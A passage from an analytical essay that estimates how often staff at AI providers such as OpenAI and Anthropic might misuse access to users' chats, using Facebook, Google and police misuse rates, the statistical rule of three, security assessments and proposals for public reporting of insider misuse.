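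The table applies both rates to these headcounts, then corrects for undetected misuse using detection rates of 20% and 50%. The 20% rate is close to what Stamos's guess about Facebook implied, and 50% is the top of the range that the police and NSA records suggested.

| Headcount | Facebook's rate: caught per year | If the company finds 50% | If it finds 20% | Google's rate: caught per year | If the company finds 50% | If it finds 20% |
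|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented provider, 5,000 | 9 | 19 | 47 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI in March 2026, 4,500 | 8 | 17 | 42 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's target, 8,000 | 15 | 30 | 75 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, 5,300 | 10 | 20 | 49 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The Facebook columns assume that every employee can open chats, but both companies say they restrict access. If one in ten OpenAI employees had access, which is a guess, that would be 800 people once the company reached its target headcount. Facebook's rate would then predict about 1.5 caught cases a year instead of 15, and between 3 and 7.5 actual cases. The Google columns don't need this adjustment, but they assume that an AI company gives access to the same share of its staff as Google did.

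The contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers should stay out of this sum, because they apparently can't look up a particular person.

### What the lack of known cases rules out

There seems to be no public case of someone at an AI provider looking up a person's chats for private reasons. When no cases have occurred in N person-years, the statistical rule of three puts the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 ÷ N. The rule works because, if cases are independent and the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3.

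For 10,000 person-years without a case, the limit is:

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3 per 1,000 person-years

At Facebook's rate, 10,000 person-years of access would have produced about 19 cases of misuse, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 100 million. So if AI providers had that much access and no misuse, their staff would be behaving much better than Facebook's did.

They have probably had far fewer. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, gives early headcounts, apparently for 2023, when OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300. Anthropic still had only about 940 at the end of 2024. If both companies grew at a steady percentage rate between the published figures, and OpenAI has kept to its hiring plan, they had accumulated about 13,000 employee-years between them by the end of September 2026. With one employee in ten having access, that is 1,300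 person-years, and the limit becomes:

3 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 2.3 per 1,000 person-years

Facebook's old rate of 1.9 is below that, so a clean record to date would not rule it out, even if the two companies had found and announced every case.

AI providers may not have found or announced every case, and the rule of three can fail badly when a company keeps its cases private. In early 2016, nobody outside Facebook seems to have known about its 52 dismissals. An outsider who applied the rule to Facebook's 27,900 person-years would have put the upper limit at 0.11 dismissals per 1,000 person-years, but the company had fired people at 17 times that rate.

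Dividing the upper limit by the share of caught cases that become public corrects for those that don't. With 10,000 person-years and one caught case in ten becoming public, the limit rises from 0.3 to 3 per 1,000 person-years. At that number of person-years, Facebook's rate is ruled out only if more than about one caught case in six becomes public. With the more realistic 1,300 person-years and one case in ten becoming public, the limit is about 23 per 1,000, so the lack of public cases rules out rampant snooping but little else.

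### Reasons to expect more misuse than at Facebook

The surveyed ChatGPT users rated their chats as more sensitive than email, which makes a chat history more tempting to a jealous former partner. But the difference from Facebook may be smaller than this suggests. Facebook's engineers could already read private messages and see where people were, and the men it fired often wanted only to find out where a woman was, which a chat history might not have told them.

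AI providers have been hiring much faster than Facebook did when its workforce grew by 47% in the year to September 2017. Anthropic's workforce grew about 5.6 times in 21 months, so more than four in five of its employees joined after 2024. OpenAI would have to hire about 12 people a day to reach its staffing target, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. There is no good evidence that new staff snoop more than others, but a company growing this fast may neglect to narrow employees' permissions, as Facebook did.

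Contractors add risk mainly through careless sharing and bribery, as at Coinbase. An AI provider that outsources support or abuse work would face the same risk. How much of this work AI providers outsource isn't public, so it is hard to say whether they are more exposed than Facebook, where about 6,000 of the people with access seem to have worked for other companies.

### How well AI companies resist insiders

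AI companies' controls are also new, and outsiders know about them mostly from assessments of whether someone could steal the companies' technology. In 2024 the US research organisation RAND warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* that protecting models would take much more investment than companies were on course to make. The report defined five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last.

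In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended those levels to the know-how behind the models and identified 44 ways to steal it. The experts they consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the least capable. Their benchmark includes a formal insider-threat programme only from level 3.

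The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges leading AI companies to be at roughly level 3, which it describes as meant to disrupt insiders and cybercrime groups but not attackers with greater resources. This is one writer's estimate for a whole industry, and a company could protect its models well and its chats much less well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tells AI companies in its *Foundational Security Practices* to run insider-threat detection programmes, but this guidance does not show how well they do so.

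Anthropic has been fairly frank about the limits of its security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what AI companies should tell regulators, quotes the company's February 2026 risk report. According to that report, sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for Anthropic's security standard at the time because stopping them would need more investment than the company had made. The proposal gives insiders working with state intelligence services as an example.

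None of these assessments includes a rate of misuse, because experts judged what attackers could do rather than counting what staff had done. They also concern models and research secrets, not user content. Hundreds of people may need to open small parts of user content every day, and a snooper can do harm by reading one page without copying anything.

If a company can't reliably stop a foreign government's agent from stealing its models, it probably can't reliably stop one from looking up a dissident's data either, and a 20% detection rate may be too high an estimate for such agents. AI companies also attract spies who want to steal research, which wasn't a motive at Twitter, and a government could later ask those same spies to look up specific users.

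### Reasons to expect less

A particular person's chats are harder to find than their Facebook profile was, because a worker at an AI provider would usually need the email address or phone number behind the account, not just a name. This would do little to stop a worker from looking up a former partner, whose email address they probably know, but it would prevent much of the idle snooping on people they had just met. Romantic interest was behind most of Facebook's cases, so this difference could matter quite a lot.

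Logging is probably better too, since OpenAI says it logs and monitors all access to user content. The hospital trial suggests that logging works well if someone acts on the log the same day, but Uber's and Lyft's logs seem to have helped little. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which case it resembles.

Journalists and lawyers are watching AI companies closely. Two ChatGPT users apparently sued OpenAI two days after the story about its chat reviewers came out, and a proven case of an employee stalking a user would do the company far more damage. That gives managers a strong reason to prevent misuse, but also a reason to dismiss a snooper quietly. Employees who snoop probably aren't thinking about the company's reputation at the time.

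AI companies' own staff are also very well paid. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 people in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026). Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Even divided by its larger September headcount of 5,300, that is nearly $600,000 per person for six months.

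Pay makes bribery more expensive. Suppose an employee who costs £2.3 million a year would lose six months' pay if dismissed and has a 10% chance of being caught:

0.10 × £1,150,000 = £115,000

The same calculation gave $300 for the hypothetical support worker and about $4,800 for a ChatGPT reviewer. The £115,000 figure is too high for most staff, because employment costs include more than pay, a few huge share awards can raise an average, and the people who handle abuse reports are unlikely to be the best paid. A government could also pay that much, since Abouammo received $300,000 and a watch. Facebook's engineers were well paid too, and high pay does not prevent misuse motivated by jealousy.

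### A narrower range

Many of these arguments are about how many people can misuse data, not how often each of them will. For example, role-based access reduces the number of people with access, but the one-in-ten guess already allows for that, so using it to justify a lower rate per person would count its effect twice.

For the people who do have access, Facebook's 1.9 per 1,000 seems a sensible upper figure for personal snooping that the company catches, given how open its systems were. A reasonable lower figure is the 0.6 per 1,000 that California's police agencies reported in 2024. Like safety reviewers, police officers look up individuals as part of their work, under rules and with logs. With 800 people who can open a named user's chats, the range is:

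800 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.5 caught cases a year

800 × 1.9 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.5 caught cases a year

Correcting for detection rates of 50% and 20% gives about one to seven actual cases a year. For Anthropic, with 530 people, the range would be roughly one to five. If either company lets only 100 people open chats, its estimate falls proportionally to less than one case a year. If it lets thousands do so, the estimate rises to the levels in the table. The number of people with access adds more uncertainty to these estimates than any of the arguments about intimacy or pay.

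The range is also consistent with how few cases the public has heard about. If a company catches one person a year and one case in ten becomes public, people would hear of a case about every ten years.

### Rare cases with many victims

In a forecast of the number of cases, an employee who reads one chat counts the same as one who copies a million. Most of the men Facebook fired seem to have looked up one woman or a few, while Ruiz broke into about 6,000 Yahoo accounts on his own. If 50 ordinary snoopers opened two accounts each, they would expose 100 in total, a sixtieth as many as Ruiz did.

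Past cases are a poor guide to how often employees at an AI provider will search across huge numbers of users. Suppose none of Facebook's 52 cases involved such a search. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the rate at 0.11 per 1,000 person-years, or one every 12 years at a provider where 800 people have access. But zero cases would also be consistent with one every thousand years. Even the upper limit may not apply to an AI provider, because Facebook's engineers in 2015 had no model that could read a million people's messages for about $5,000.

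The expected number of people affected can still be large. If an insider searched a million users' chats once in a thousand years, the average would be 1,000 users a year:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 users a year

Seven snoopers who each opened two accounts would affect 14 users. These numbers measure exposure, not harm. Having a model skim your chats for a keyword is usually much less harmful than having a former partner read them, but it could be far worse if the search puts you on a list of a government's critics.

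Agents raise a different problem because they can act as well as store text. A user might let an agent such as OpenAI's Dots send email and make purchases. An insider who took control of it could write to the user's employer, spend money or reset passwords on other services, as Ruiz did through Yahoo accounts. The closest precedent is the account takeovers by Meta workers. The insiders who could do this are probably the engineers who run the system, not the staff who read chats, so a company would need to count them separately.

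When events are this rare, a company can learn more by testing its defences than by counting past cases. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends penetration tests that simulate a hostile insider, including an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service. The same method would work for user content. A company could ask a trusted engineer to run an unapproved search over artificial chats and see how long it takes anyone to stop it.

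That proposal divides the evidence for safety into means, motive and opportunity, and it warns that arguments based on a lack of means weaken fastest as models improve. The argument that employees can't read user data in bulk has already weakened, because a model can now do it easily.

### Figures that would narrow the range

A few annual totals from AI providers would replace most of the guesses above. The most useful is the average number of employees and contractors who could open a named user's content that year. Providers should separately count reviewers who see only chats without names, and people who can run a model over many accounts or control users' agents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* already asks for approximate numbers of staff and contractors at each level of access, along with security violations and the number of people flagged, but for internal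 models, not user data.

A company should report the number of confirmed violations and the outcome of each, including warnings, which Google's count of dismissals left out. It should also report how it found each case and how many accounts the person opened, because the same number of violations could involve employees who each looked at one account or someone who opened many, as Ruiz did.

That proposal would send insider-threat details to regulators in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them to avoid detection. This is a fair reason to hide how alerts work, but a much weaker reason to hide yearly misuse totals, since a snooper would learn very little from them. California's police agencies have reported theirs for years.

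The totals should also include the results of a random audit, to show how much misuse the company misses. By the rule of three, if auditors checked 3,000 randomly chosen lookups and found a proper reason for every one, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was improper. A company with 100,000 lookups a day could still have up to 100 improper ones, so it would need a much larger sample, or one that concentrated on lookups with no matching support case.

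Small companies, or those with few people who can open chats, would take a long time to produce a meaningful rate alone. Pooling helps. If five providers each had 1,000 people with access and together confirmed no cases in two years, that would be 10,000 person-years. If their audits also showed that they caught half of all misuse, the upper limit on the true rate would be:

3 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5) = 0.6 per 1,000 person-years
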